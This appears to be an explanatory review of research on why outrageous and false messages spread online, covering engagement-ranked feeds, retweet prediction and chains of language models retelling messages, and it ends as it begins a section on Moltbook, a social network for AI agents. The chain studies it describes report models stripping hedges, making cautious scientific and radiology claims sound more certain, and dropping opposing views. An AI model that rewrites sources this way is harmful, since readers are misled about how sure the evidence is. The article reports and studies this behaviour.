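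They classified each link by the professional quality ratings of the site that published it. They measured outrage by counting angry-face reactions on Facebook and by using software that detects outrage in replies on Twitter. They repeated the comparison on four pairs of datasets, some built from links and sites that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation, had posted.

| Data | Facebook: coefficient for angry reactions | Twitter: odds ratio for outrage in replies |
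|---|---|---|
| Articles posted by the Russian agency, 2017 | 1.63 | 2.66 |
| Sites the agency had linked to, 2020–21 | 2.33 | 1.87 |
| Reliable and unreliable sites shared by the same users, 2020–21 | 1.23 | 1.57 |
| Sites rated on a continuous quality scale, 2020–21 | 1.97 | 1.35 |

Lower-quality sites drew more outrage in all eight comparisons. If 20% of replies to links to reliable sites expressed outrage, an odds ratio of 1.57 would mean about 28% for unreliable ones. The third row is the most useful because it compares links shared by the same users, which reduces the chance that the gap appears only because people who share dubious sites have angrier followers. The gap was smaller there than in the first two rows, but still clear.

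The ratings apply to sites, not individual claims. McLoughlin and colleagues checked that their low-rated sites were more likely to publish stories that fact-checkers found false, but unreliable sites also publish true stories. Some readers may also have been outraged at the article itself because they recognised it as false.

Outrage was also associated with more sharing. Tweets that drew outraged replies had 2.4 to 10 times as many shares, depending on the dataset and the type of site. Those ratios almost certainly overstate the effect, since a tweet that reaches more people gets more shares and more replies of every kind. On Facebook, the researchers could control for audience size, and the link between anger and sharing remained.

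Their experiment is better evidence that outrage causes sharing. In it, 730 Americans saw 20 headlines that Snopes had rated true or false, half chosen because they provoked outrage in a pilot test. People were more willing to share the outrageous headlines, and the effect was the same for true and false ones. Outrage would therefore give false stories an advantage only if they provoked it more often, as the comparison of sites suggests.

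### Sharing on purpose

McLoughlin and colleagues think people often share outrageous stories to show loyalty to a group or take a moral stand, and neither aim requires the story to be true. Someone caught sharing a false story can say it would be "outrageous if true". On this view, reminding people about accuracy may not help much.

To support this, they looked at Facebook links that people shared without opening. Links with more angry reactions had more of these shares, and the association was a little stronger for unreliable sites (coefficients of 0.63, 0.33 and 0.31 in three datasets) than for reliable ones (0.50, 0.31 and 0.30). But the other emotional reactions showed similar associations. People who share without reading may also be inattentive rather than indifferent to the truth. In a second experiment, outrage did not affect how well 745 people told true headlines from false ones.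 That result is consistent with both inattention and indifference, because the researchers had asked those people to think about accuracy.

*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* mentions trolling and a "need for chaos" as other deliberate motives. People may also pass on a ridiculous story because it is funny. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, put more weight on the platforms, where posts that grab attention earn likes and then more exposure, whether or not they are accurate. They conclude that reducing misinformation requires changing these rewards.

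The accounts overlap. In Pennycook and colleagues' model, people who forget about accuracy still share for some reason, such as pleasing their followers or signalling which group they belong to. The accounts disagree about whether these people would stop if they thought about accuracy. The prompt experiments show that some would, but not that most would, since even in the surveys a brief prompt reduced willingness to share false headlines by only about 10%. The surveys also remove most of the reward for deliberate sharing, because participants have no friends to amuse and no likes to collect.

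### How much false news, and who shares it

Most people rarely share false news. In Lin and Pennycook's Facebook sample, 93.5% of users shared no post flagged as misinformation in the week before the trial, and 60.6% of those who did share any shared only one. The sample deliberately included about 350,000 extra users who repeatedly shared misinformation. Even if all of them shared some that week, at least 5.5% of the ordinary users did too, which would be millions of people in a country the size of the United States.

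Pennycook and Rand cite analyses of Twitter and Facebook in which conservatives shared more fake news than liberals, and conservatives in their own more representative surveys were also less discerning. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) reports that conservative users mostly consumed news from lower-quality sites, a tendency that grew stronger toward the political extreme. The supply of low-quality news was also concentrated, and its share of engagement fell abruptly twice, each time when a particular set of sites disappeared.

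Estimates of the total amount of misinformation vary widely, as McLoughlin and colleagues note, largely because definitions differ. Pennycook and colleagues selected Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars. Only 0.9% of the rated news links these users shared went to fake news sites, but another 45.7% went to hyperpartisan sites that publish misleading content. Whether these users seem to share misinformation rarely or often therefore depends on whether hyperpartisan sites count.

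False stories can spread further than true ones on average and still make up a small share of what people see. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 news posts, 100 of them false, and that true posts reach 8 users on average and false posts reach 43, as in Vosoughi and colleagues' data. If views are proportional to reach, the false posts get 4,300 of 83,500 views, or 5.1%, even though the average false post reaches more than five times as many users as the average true one. False posts would have to be about 16% of all posts to get half the views.

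Most users would see less than 5.1%, because the audience is concentrated too. If everyone sees 100 posts and a tenth of the users account for 80% of the false views, those users see about 41 false posts each and everyone else sees about one. The averages of 8 and 43 come from rumours that fact-checkers had investigated, so the ratio for ordinary news could be quite different.

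## How much of a message's success its content explains

True and false cascades vary a lot around the averages that Vosoughi and colleagues report. A message's success also depends on who posts it, how the platform ranks it, and luck. Luck is hard to study because a message normally spreads only once, so researchers can't check whether it would go viral again under the same conditions.

### The same songs in eight separate worlds

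*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a way to rerun a small market. Visitors to the study's website, Music Lab, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. Most of the 14,341 participants came from Bolt, a website popular with American teenagers and young adults.

The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. They divided everyone else among eight "worlds", where people could also see how many times earlier members of their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads. The worlds had the same songs and similar people, so a song could do better in one than in another only through accidents, such as what the first few visitors picked.

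The experiment ran twice, each time with about 700 people per world and 1,400 in the independent group. The first time, each person saw the songs in a random order. The second time, each world's most downloaded songs came first.

Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in its world. They called its share in the independent group its "quality", which here means its appeal to people who didn't know what others had chosen. The unpredictability of song $i$ was the average gap between its shares in two worlds:

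$$u_i = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k} |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|$$

where $m_{i,j}$ is the song's share in world $j$, and 28 is the number of pairs that eight worlds make. If there were only three worlds, and a song took 2%, 2% and 8% of downloads, the gaps would be 0, 6 and 6 points, and the average 4.

Some gaps between worlds would appear by chance even without social influence, because a song averaged only about 17 downloads per world in the first experiment. The researchers therefore split the independent group into random halves, each about the size of one world, and compared the gaps between halves with the gaps between worlds. The gaps between worlds were larger in both experiments. Downloads were also more concentrated on a few songs in all eight worlds than in the independent group. The gaps between worlds and the concentration of downloads were both greater in the second experiment, which listed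 the most popular songs first.

Better songs still did better on average. The best rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs had the least predictable market shares, because they became enormous hits in some worlds and only modest ones in others.

The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the comparisons within each. The participants differed (36% were female in the first and 74% in the second). In the second experiment, a song at the top of the list also had both a high download count and a prominent position, and the design can't separate their effects.

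The median participant listened to only one song, so the songs competed for listeners, and one song's early lead probably drew some away from the others. The false version of a story could displace the true one in the same way, through a few lucky early shares, without any advantage in its content. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment, with 12,207 participants, in which researchers inverted the popularity rankings that participants saw. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inverted ranking did not hold for the market as a whole.

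### Predicting retweets before they happen

Music Lab was much simpler than a real platform. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tested how well models could predict the number of retweets a tweet would get, using only what was known before anyone had seen it. They collected 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to 100 popular English-language websites. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week.

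They scored the predictions by $R^2$, the fraction of the variation in retweet counts that a model explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \hat{s}_i)^2}{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is a tweet's actual number of retweets, $\hat{s}_i$ is the predicted number, and $\bar{s}$ is the average. A model that always predicts the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

| What the model knew | $R^2$ |
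|---|---|
| The link's website, subject and topic, the time of the tweet, and a spam score | close to 0 |
| The same, plus how many retweets the link had received in the past | below 0.05 |
| The author's followers, accounts followed, number of tweets and account age | nearly 0.2 |
| The same, plus the author's average retweets in the past | 0.42 |
| The same, for the 183 million tweets with complete data | 0.48 |

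Adding a message's content to its author's record barely improved the predictions, and the author's past retweets alone predicted almost as well as all the information combined.

These results do not show that content is unimportant. The content measures were crude, and none recorded whether the link was true, angry or surprising. The link's past retweets could have captured such qualities, but Martin and colleagues counted them only up to early January, so a story published in February had none on record. An author's past retweets also partly reflect content, since someone who always writes gripping tweets will have been retweeted often.

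$R^2$ also mostly reflects the largest cascades. Suppose 99 accounts get 2 retweets per tweet and one gets 1,000, and half of each account's tweets contain a word that raises retweets by 20%. Knowing the account would explain 99% of the variation, while knowing only whether a tweet contained the word would explain about 0.01%, even though the word helps every tweet that contains it. The estimate of 13% more retweets per moral-emotional word is therefore compatible with content explaining almost none of the variation.

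To estimate how much of the rest was luck, Martin and colleagues simulated cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users. They repeated each cascade 1,000 times with the same starting account and the same reproduction number (the average number of new shares per share). When all posts had the same reproduction number, and it was in the range that best matched their data (0.2 to 0.3), a forecaster who knew both would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.93. When the number averaged 0.2 but varied between posts by 15%, the best possible $R^2$ fell to 0.60, because posts with higher reproduction numbers have larger and more erratic cascades. The network lacked the clusters of friends found in real ones, so the exact limits are uncertain.

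Averages are much easier to predict than single cases. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter study whose model explained about 34% of the variation between individual cascades but 98% of the variation between group averages. Studies of thousands of rumours can therefore find a real difference in how true and false ones spread, even though it is hard to tell from the success of any one false story why it spread.

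### One author, one link, two wordings

The effect of wording is hard to study largely because the author and the topic affect both the words and the retweets. Tan, Lee and Pang (2014), in *The effect of wording on message propagation*, noticed that people often tweet the same link twice in different words. For example, a CNN account tweeted twice about Paula Broadwell, a woman caught up in a scandal. The tweet about her hopes for a "normal life" got 5 retweets, and the one about new photos and her family's fight with the media got 29.

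From 1.77 million such pairs, the researchers kept 11,404 in which the author had more than 5,000 followers, the second tweet came within 12 hours, the wording differed substantially and one tweet clearly did better. They set the follower and time limits using pairs with identical text. Within those limits, the second copy got about as many retweets as the first on average, and the correlation between the two counts was 0.85. The first copy's count explained only about 73% of the variation in the second copy's.

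Tan and colleagues asked 106 people to pick the more successful tweet in pairs drawn from a sample of 100. They were right 61.3% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. A program trained on such pairs was right on 65.6% of 1,770 new pairs.

They also trained a model on the 10,000 most retweeted and 10,000 least retweeted tweets, along with the posters' follower counts and the posting times. It was 98.8% accurate at telling those two groups apart, but only about 55% accurate on the pairs. Removing the follower counts didn't help. A model can therefore be excellent at recognising viral tweets and still be poor at predicting which wording would make a given tweet spread.

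When the same author tweeted the same link in different words, the more successful version tended to be longer and to include more verbs, nouns and numbers. It also tended to have more positive words and more negative words, which supports the finding that emotion increases sharing. The researchers tested whether these differences were reliable but did not estimate how many more retweets each was associated with.

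The 65.6% doesn't measure how much of a message's success wording explains. The researchers kept only pairs with unusually large differences in retweets, so wording probably matters less in a typical pair. Some of the large differences must also have been due to luck, which no program could predict. The two versions often emphasised different facts, so "wording" here includes some choice of content.

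### What an engagement-ranked feed selects

Twitter showed tweets in chronological order when Tan and colleagues did their study, so ranking could not favour one wording over the other. Feeds that rank by predicted engagement also affect which posts readers see before they can decide what to share.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's algorithm to measure what this stage favours. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated both sets in random order, without being told which was which.

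The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations. The last column converts each difference into the chance that a random tweet from the ranked feed scores higher than a random one from the chronological feed, assuming the ratings follow bell curves.

| Rating | Difference | Chance that the ranked tweet scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 | 70% |
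| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 | 63% |
| Reader's own anger, all tweets | +0.27 | 58% |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | 57% |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 | 57% |
| Wanted to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 | 52% |
| Wanted to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 | 45% |

Users barely preferred the ranked tweets overall, and they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. In Twitter's own experiments, the ranked feed had increased the time people spent on the platform. Engagement is therefore a poor measure of what people say they want, at least in politics.

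Milli and colleagues also built each person a feed of the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger than the ranked feed. It was also less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The audit covered only one moment and did not check whether the tweets were true.

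Ranking also depends on popularity. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* reports that the algorithm reduced the visibility of tweets with no likes by about 88%. But the study measured likes weeks after the tweets appeared, so some tweets may have had no likes because few people saw them.

### Experiments that change the feed

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. The median post in the ranked feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological one. News organisations wrote 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one, while political activists wrote 22% and 27% respectively.

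That is a kind of displacement, since a feed has limited space and posts by activists and entertainers took places that would have gone to news outlets. But it is weak evidence about accuracy, because activists and news outlets can each be right or wrong.

Switching from the chronological to the ranked feed made users' opinions on policy and current events about 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. A chronological feed can therefore still reflect earlier ranking.

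William Brady, whose team had estimated the effect of moral-emotional words, led an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), an engagement-ranked feed showed users roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the 2024 US election, and nearly 80% more after it. But the ranking did not significantly change how much users posted, liked or shared.

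*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different rankings could reduce hostility between political parties. The researchers used a browser extension to change the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. They tried five alternatives, such as promoting posts that people on both sides would value. Together these reduced the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), an earlier ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X, found a shift of 2.1 points.

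Stray and colleagues' results for time spent on the platforms are more relevant to spread. The new rankings had tiny effects on active use, and the direction depended on the platform. They reduced it by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X.

Ranked feeds may annoy people because of the kinds of engagement they count. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values expressed in the X feeds of 715 Americans with the values those people said they held. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with users' values. Replies make up less than 7% of interactions but count for far more than likes in the ranking, and people often reply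 to posts that infuriate them.

### One trait, three measured effects

Suppose 1.0% of the people who see a calm post share it, and 1.1% of those who see an angry version do. A chronological feed shows each version to 10,000 people, so the calm one gets 100 shares and the angry one 110. An engagement-ranked feed might show the angry version to 20,000 people, and it would get 220 shares. If angry readers repost without replying, a feed that puts more weight on replies might show it to only 5,000 people, and it would get 55.

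| Feed | Shares of the calm version | Shares of the angry version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 100 | 110 | 1.10 |
| Ranked by likes and reposts | 100 | 220 | 2.20 |
| Ranked mainly by replies | 100 | 55 | 0.55 |

Readers behave identically in all three cases, but a researcher who counted only shares would report three different effects of anger. Counting views as well would solve this problem, but the sharing rates could still change. Other readers could respond to anger differently, and if everyone in a network followed the same accounts, both versions would run out of new readers sooner.

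The observed link between a trait and sharing therefore depends on the people, the network, the ranking and luck, and researchers need to measure it again when the people, network or ranking changes. Replacing people with AI agents changes the readers, and usually the network and ranking too. So the finding of 13% more retweets per moral-emotional word can't be used as an estimate for agents, nor can votes on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, be used to estimate what people would share.

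Researchers can measure how often individual agents share a message by randomly assigning them different versions of it. To learn how far the message would spread, they also need several independent runs of the same network, like the eight worlds in Music Lab. Salganik and colleagues took five months to recruit enough people for those worlds, but researchers can restart a simulated network of agents from the same state as often as their budget allows.

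## Chains of AI models retelling a message

A transmission chain is a single line of agents, the simplest network to restart. Each agent receives only the previous agent's version of a message and passes on its own, as in the game of telephone. Psychologists have run such chains with people since at least 1932, often with only three people per chain. Chains of language models can be much longer.

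Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran 100-step chains with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each step used a fresh copy of the model with no memory of earlier steps. Every copy received the previous text and the same instruction: "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent." After the last step, the model got a slightly different instruction, to share the information with a human reader. The model's wording varies from run to run, so the researchers ran 100 chains from each starting text.

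The instruction asks for the important parts, which invites each copy to cut. The results therefore depend partly on what Gemini treats as important.

### Which facts last

The first starting text was an invented news article of 195 words. It describes a city council voting 6–3 to spend $4.7 million on renovating three libraries, and a councilman warning that the budget is "likely to increase". Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details from the article. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 details (34%) survived, and the text had shrunk to about 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number of surviving details stayed at about nine.

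The city's name survived in every chain, and sums of money and quantities usually lasted too. The vote count survived in 30% of chains and the average date in 35%. Hedges, quotations and most percentages were lost early, with fewer than half left after one to three steps. Telling the model to write for a human reader didn't restore any of these details, because the model had only 50 words to work from when it wrote the last copy.

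Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that tentative claims sound settled when they lose their hedges. This study is weak evidence for that, because claims such as the councilman's view that the timeline was unrealistic disappeared as quickly as the hedges did. Leaving out his objection makes a summary one-sided, but it doesn't make the objection sound more certain.

### Convergence on moderate confidence

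Their second study tested confidence directly. Ten short texts made the same points about artificial sweeteners and weight, in language ranging from "might be considered by some" to "mathematical fact". Their assertiveness scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, the hedged texts had become more assertive and the assertive texts less so, and their average scores were all within 0.6 points of each other, around 4.4.

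The texts that started out more assertive were still slightly more assertive at the end, by 0.25 points or 0.45 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a random final text from the half that started out assertive would outscore one from the hedged half about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Readers can therefore tell very little from the final wording about how sure the original author was.

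Whether this makes a message less accurate depends on how certain the original sounds. The most assertive text called weight loss a "biological certainty", and toning that down made it more accurate. For real scientific and medical prose, newer evidence suggests that models more often make claims sound too certain. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models from different families to rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. A sixth model judged which version expressed more certainty, after the researchers had checked its judgements against those of 129 people. When the models rewrote findings as newspaper reports, 44 to 75% of the results differed in certainty from the source. Most models raised certainty at least 1.5 times as often as they lowered it.

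Both studies found that models make hedged text more assertive and assertive text less so, but they differ on which effect is stronger. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, the most assertive texts changed most, probably because they were absurd. Scientists and radiologists hedge a lot and rarely use phrases like "pure delusion", so moving their writing toward moderate confidence mostly makes it more confident.

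Belem and colleagues also tested repeated paraphrasing. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, made 20% of radiology sentences more certain than the original after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first rewrite. Using a bigger model helped only sometimes. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the newspaper rewrites, compared with 75% for Haiku, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version. Adding instructions to preserve the meaning and certainty and to invent nothing cut the average rate of certainty changes from 64% to 42%. With those instructions, the remaining errors were about as likely to lower the certainty as to raise it.

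### Where chains settle

A state that chains approach from many starting points is called an attractor. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, worked out a way to measure one. They ran chains of 50 steps from 20 human-written texts, using six models that are now old, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. They measured each text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and for each property they fitted a line:

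$$\text{final value} = I + s \times \text{initial value}$$

If $s$ is 0, every chain ends in the same place, wherever it starts. The attractor's position is $I/(1-s)$ and its strength is $1-s$. With $I = 3$ and $s = 0.25$, the attractor is at 4 and has a strength of 0.75. A text that starts at 8 ends at 5, one that starts at 0 ends at 3, and one that starts at 4 stays there.

The same measure applies roughly to the sweetener texts. The gap between the five more hedged and the five more assertive texts shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, so $s$ is about 0.08 and the strength is about 0.92.

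Perez and colleagues found that attraction was weakest when the models had to rephrase a text without changing its meaning, stronger when they took inspiration from it, and strongest when they continued it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and fell quickly to almost zero. The position of the attractor often depended on the model. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama 3 made texts shorter, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral made them longer, so not all models converge on a 50-word summary as Gemini did.

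Results after a single step also may not predict results later in the chain. In one condition, a Mistral model's output was less toxic than that of the smaller Llama 3 after the first step, but Llama's was much less toxic after nine. Some chains may never settle on a particular wording. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that repeated rephrasing can either fall into a small set of recurring sentences or keep producing new ones, depending on the input and on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are.

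### Arguments that share one message

Ghafouri and Ferrara also gave the model texts with four arguments each, on whether to allow apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes and on whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Two arguments in each text were "strong", meaning that they come readily to mind and persuade people, and two were "weak". The researchers scored each argument's survival as the fraction of its eight key phrases still present after 100 steps. They ran the chains with all four arguments together and with each argument alone. Four of the eight arguments show the pattern most clearly:

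| Argument | Type | Survival alone | Survival with the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker is a safety risk | Strong | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Free speech | Strong | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| The university's reputation | Weak | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Denser housing cuts emissions | Weak | 0.34 | 0.14 |

When strong and weak arguments shared a text, survival averaged 0.25 for the strong ones and 0.14 for the weak ones across both topics. When the models retold each argument on its own, strong arguments survived slightly better than weak ones on the housing topic and slightly worse on the speaker topic. Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally well (0.19 and 0.20).

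The arguments compete for room in a message, so this is the closest the chains come to displacement, the third step in the claim that spread beats accuracy. An argument that people find weak may still be sound, so a chain can lose good reasons without adding any false ones. But the strong arguments always came first and third and the weak ones second and fourth, so position may explain some of the gap between them. Weak arguments also lost 15 points under competition and strong ones only 3, but with eight arguments that difference could easily be chance (p = .13).

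The chains also preserved balanced texts poorly. An even-handed discussion of data privacy started with three perspectives, but on average fewer than one survived, as measured by a keyword test. The chains tended to replace "some people think" with an impersonal framework of principles or pillars. Only 59% of the final texts still acknowledged that the choice involved trade-offs.

### Emotion fades, but anger still reads as anger

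To study emotion, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions, from flat to ecstatic, of a social media post about leaving a job after five years for a new one in another city. On a scale of emotional intensity from 1 to 7, retelling lowered the most intense version from 6.75 to 3.65, the second most intense from 5.05 to 1.50, and the middle one from 4.02 to 3.17. They conclude that the chains suppress extreme emotion. But they used only one post per level, and the wording of each post must matter too, since the second most intense version ended up flatter than the middle one.

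Five other versions of the post each expressed a different emotion. A language model acting as judge picked the emotion that best described each text:

| Original emotion | Still the best label after 100 steps | After rewriting for a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Anger and anxiety, which Berger and Milkman had linked to more emailing of newspaper articles, stayed recognisable almost everywhere. This is compatible with the muting because the judge had to choose among five emotions, with no "neutral" option. A post could lose most of its emotional intensity and still be labelled angry if the other four labels fit worse.

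Disgust mostly turned into hope (61%) or anxiety (33%). The facts in the message probably contributed to the hope, since a new job and a move to Seattle sound fairly hopeful without the disgust. At the final step, a single instruction to write for a human did more to remove anxiety than 100 steps between agents.

An older experiment seems to point the other way. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023 and stories from five earlier experiments with people. They asked it to summarise and shorten each story three times in a row, with five chains per experiment. ChatGPT kept about 12 percentage points more of the negative details than of the positive ones, and kept threat-related statements far more often than other statements. It also favoured social information and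 details that fit gender stereotypes. People had shown the same preferences with the same stories.

The difference could come from the model's age or from how each study measured the retellings. Acerbi and Stubbersfield counted which original details survived, while Ghafouri and Ferrara's judge rated the text as a whole. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* also used whole-text ratings, from 1,068 people, and found that the emotion in the retellings stayed stable. It suggests that a model may keep negative details while adding new material that evens out the tone.

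Some newer evidence suggests that models other than Gemini also mute emotion. *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (2025) had four models reply to social media posts or continue them. When the posts were emotional, the models generally wrote something more neutral and less intense, although they sometimes amplified anger and fear. But the study tested one step rather than a chain, and the finding that disgust nearly disappears still comes from one post and one model.

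### What human readers made of the result

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people per study to read either an original text or the version the chain produced. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the retold version. Only 1% of those who read the retold version could name the councilman who had objected. They rated the article as less informative than readers of the original did, but supported the renovation about as much.

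Readers found the sweetener texts more credible after the retelling. On a scale from 1 to 7, the hedged text's credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 and the assertive one's from 3.42 to 4.31. Readers' willingness to share also rose, from 3.19 to 4.20 for the hedged text and from 3.10 to 3.65 for the assertive one. Both originals had scored below the midpoint for credibility, so they were easy to improve on, and the study had no normally worded original for comparison.

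The emotional posts seemed much less genuine after retelling (from 5.25 to 3.72 for the mild post and from 6.02 to 4.74 for the intense one). Willingness to share rose for the mild post and did not change for the intense one. The finding that retelling makes texts more credible therefore shouldn't be generalized to all messages.

### How much the instruction decides

How much of a message is lost in a chain of AI agents seems to depend on their instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes an audit of an earlier telephone game in which 15 agents, told to be as accurate as possible, passed a rumour along very faithfully. The auditors reran the game without that phrase and concluded that the instruction had caused the fidelity.

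In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) told every agent to pass on the complete message, which contained twelve facts such as names, deadlines and quantities. After six steps, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had kept at least 97% of the facts in all five message formats, which ranged from free prose to structured data. When the instruction also asked for every fact and the exact numbers and names, it kept every fact. Six steps are far fewer than 100, but Gemini had lost most hedges and quotations within three. Capability matters as well, since a very small model given the same instructions kept only 61 to 82% of the facts.

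Chains can preserve errors as faithfully as correct details. In the small model's chains, Zeng replaced a correct name with a wrong one halfway through. The wrong name survived to the end in 83 to 100% of chains, depending on the format, about as often as the correct name did in chains without the error. The agents had no other source to check the name against, so a better instruction could not have helped them correct it.

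Letting agents see the original can help more than giving them better instructions. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested six models in small games with hidden rules. Eight agents played one round each and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. These chains learned less than a single agent that played all eight rounds and remembered them. When each agent could read the full record of earlier rounds before writing its note, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82% of this loss in the games where it was largest. Telling agents to record their evidence changed little. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries, which every agent in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains also had to do.

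### Surviving a retelling and being chosen for sharing

Every agent in these chains is told to pass the message on, so each message has exactly one descendant, whatever it contains, and messages cannot drift toward whatever spreads best. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe what happens to the emotions as "natural selection", but selection in nature works because some variants leave more descendants than others. The chains show which parts of a message survive rewriting, but not which messages an agent would choose to share.

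In people, a detail that helps a story survive retelling does not always make them more willing to share it. For *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) wrote three short stories, each with a neutral version and a version containing one type of detail: negative, threatening or disgusting. He had 1,080 people retell them in chains of three and asked another 1,200 whether they would share them online. The negative and threatening versions survived retelling better than the neutral ones, but only the negative version made people more willing to share. The disgusting version had no advantage in either test, and people were less willing to share it anonymously. The individual results are shaky because the study used one story per type and measured stated intentions instead of real shares, but they show that a retelling experiment cannot replace a sharing experiment.

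Models also seem to choose differently from how they rewrite. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), models picking posts to show to users favoured news and social issues, longer posts, and more negative and opinionated language, whereas Gemini's retellings got shorter and calmer. In *Polarization by Default* (2026), three models all preferred polarised posts, but whether they favoured toxic ones depended on the request. Claude and Gemini clearly favoured toxic posts when asked for engaging content and avoided them when asked for informative content. In both studies, the models chose what somebody else should read, and an agent may make different choices about what to pass on itself.

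A sharing experiment has to let agents decline. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), each agent follows several others and decides whether to share a post when one of them does. An agent that declines may reconsider when more of the accounts it follows share the post. This design can measure transmissibility, which a chain fixes in advance by having every agent pass the message on.

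Rewriting can make messages less accurate even when agents have no preference about which messages to share. Suppose 1,000 agents each paraphrase a cautious radiology sentence and pass it to one new agent, and this repeats for five rounds in total. At the rate Belem and colleagues measured for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 400 of the final 1,000 copies would be more certain than the original. The overconfident copies don't need to be angrier, more novel or more popular to become more common, because paraphrasing keeps producing them from cautious ones.

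On average, about 10% of the hedges disappear in each of the five rounds, since $0.9^5 \approx 0.6$. For cautious copies to keep pace with overconfident ones, agents would have to share them about 11% more often. Hedges may disappear much faster when agents are told to share only the important parts. If half disappeared in each round, agents would have to share the cautious copies more than twice as often.

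These figures apply only when agents rewrite what they pass on. An agent that reposts a message word for word keeps any hedges in it, and one that links to the original lets the next agent check the rewritten version against it.

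## Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

Every agent in a transmission chain had to pass its message on, but agents on Moltbook, a website that opened in late January 2026, can choose which messages to answer. The site is a close copy of Reddit. Agents write posts in topic-based communities called submolts, comment on other agents' posts and vote them up or down. People can only watch. Votes add up to a score for each agent, called karma.

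A person adds an AI agent to Moltbook by pointing it at a public file of instructions for using the site. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent then checks the feed on a schedule and posts, comments and votes without anyone approving each action. Its owner steers it mainly through a written persona that sets out its interests and style.

### Who was posting

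*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the site's opening to 6 October 2026. The number of active agents peaked at about 124,000 a week during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. By October the site still got roughly 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents joined each day.

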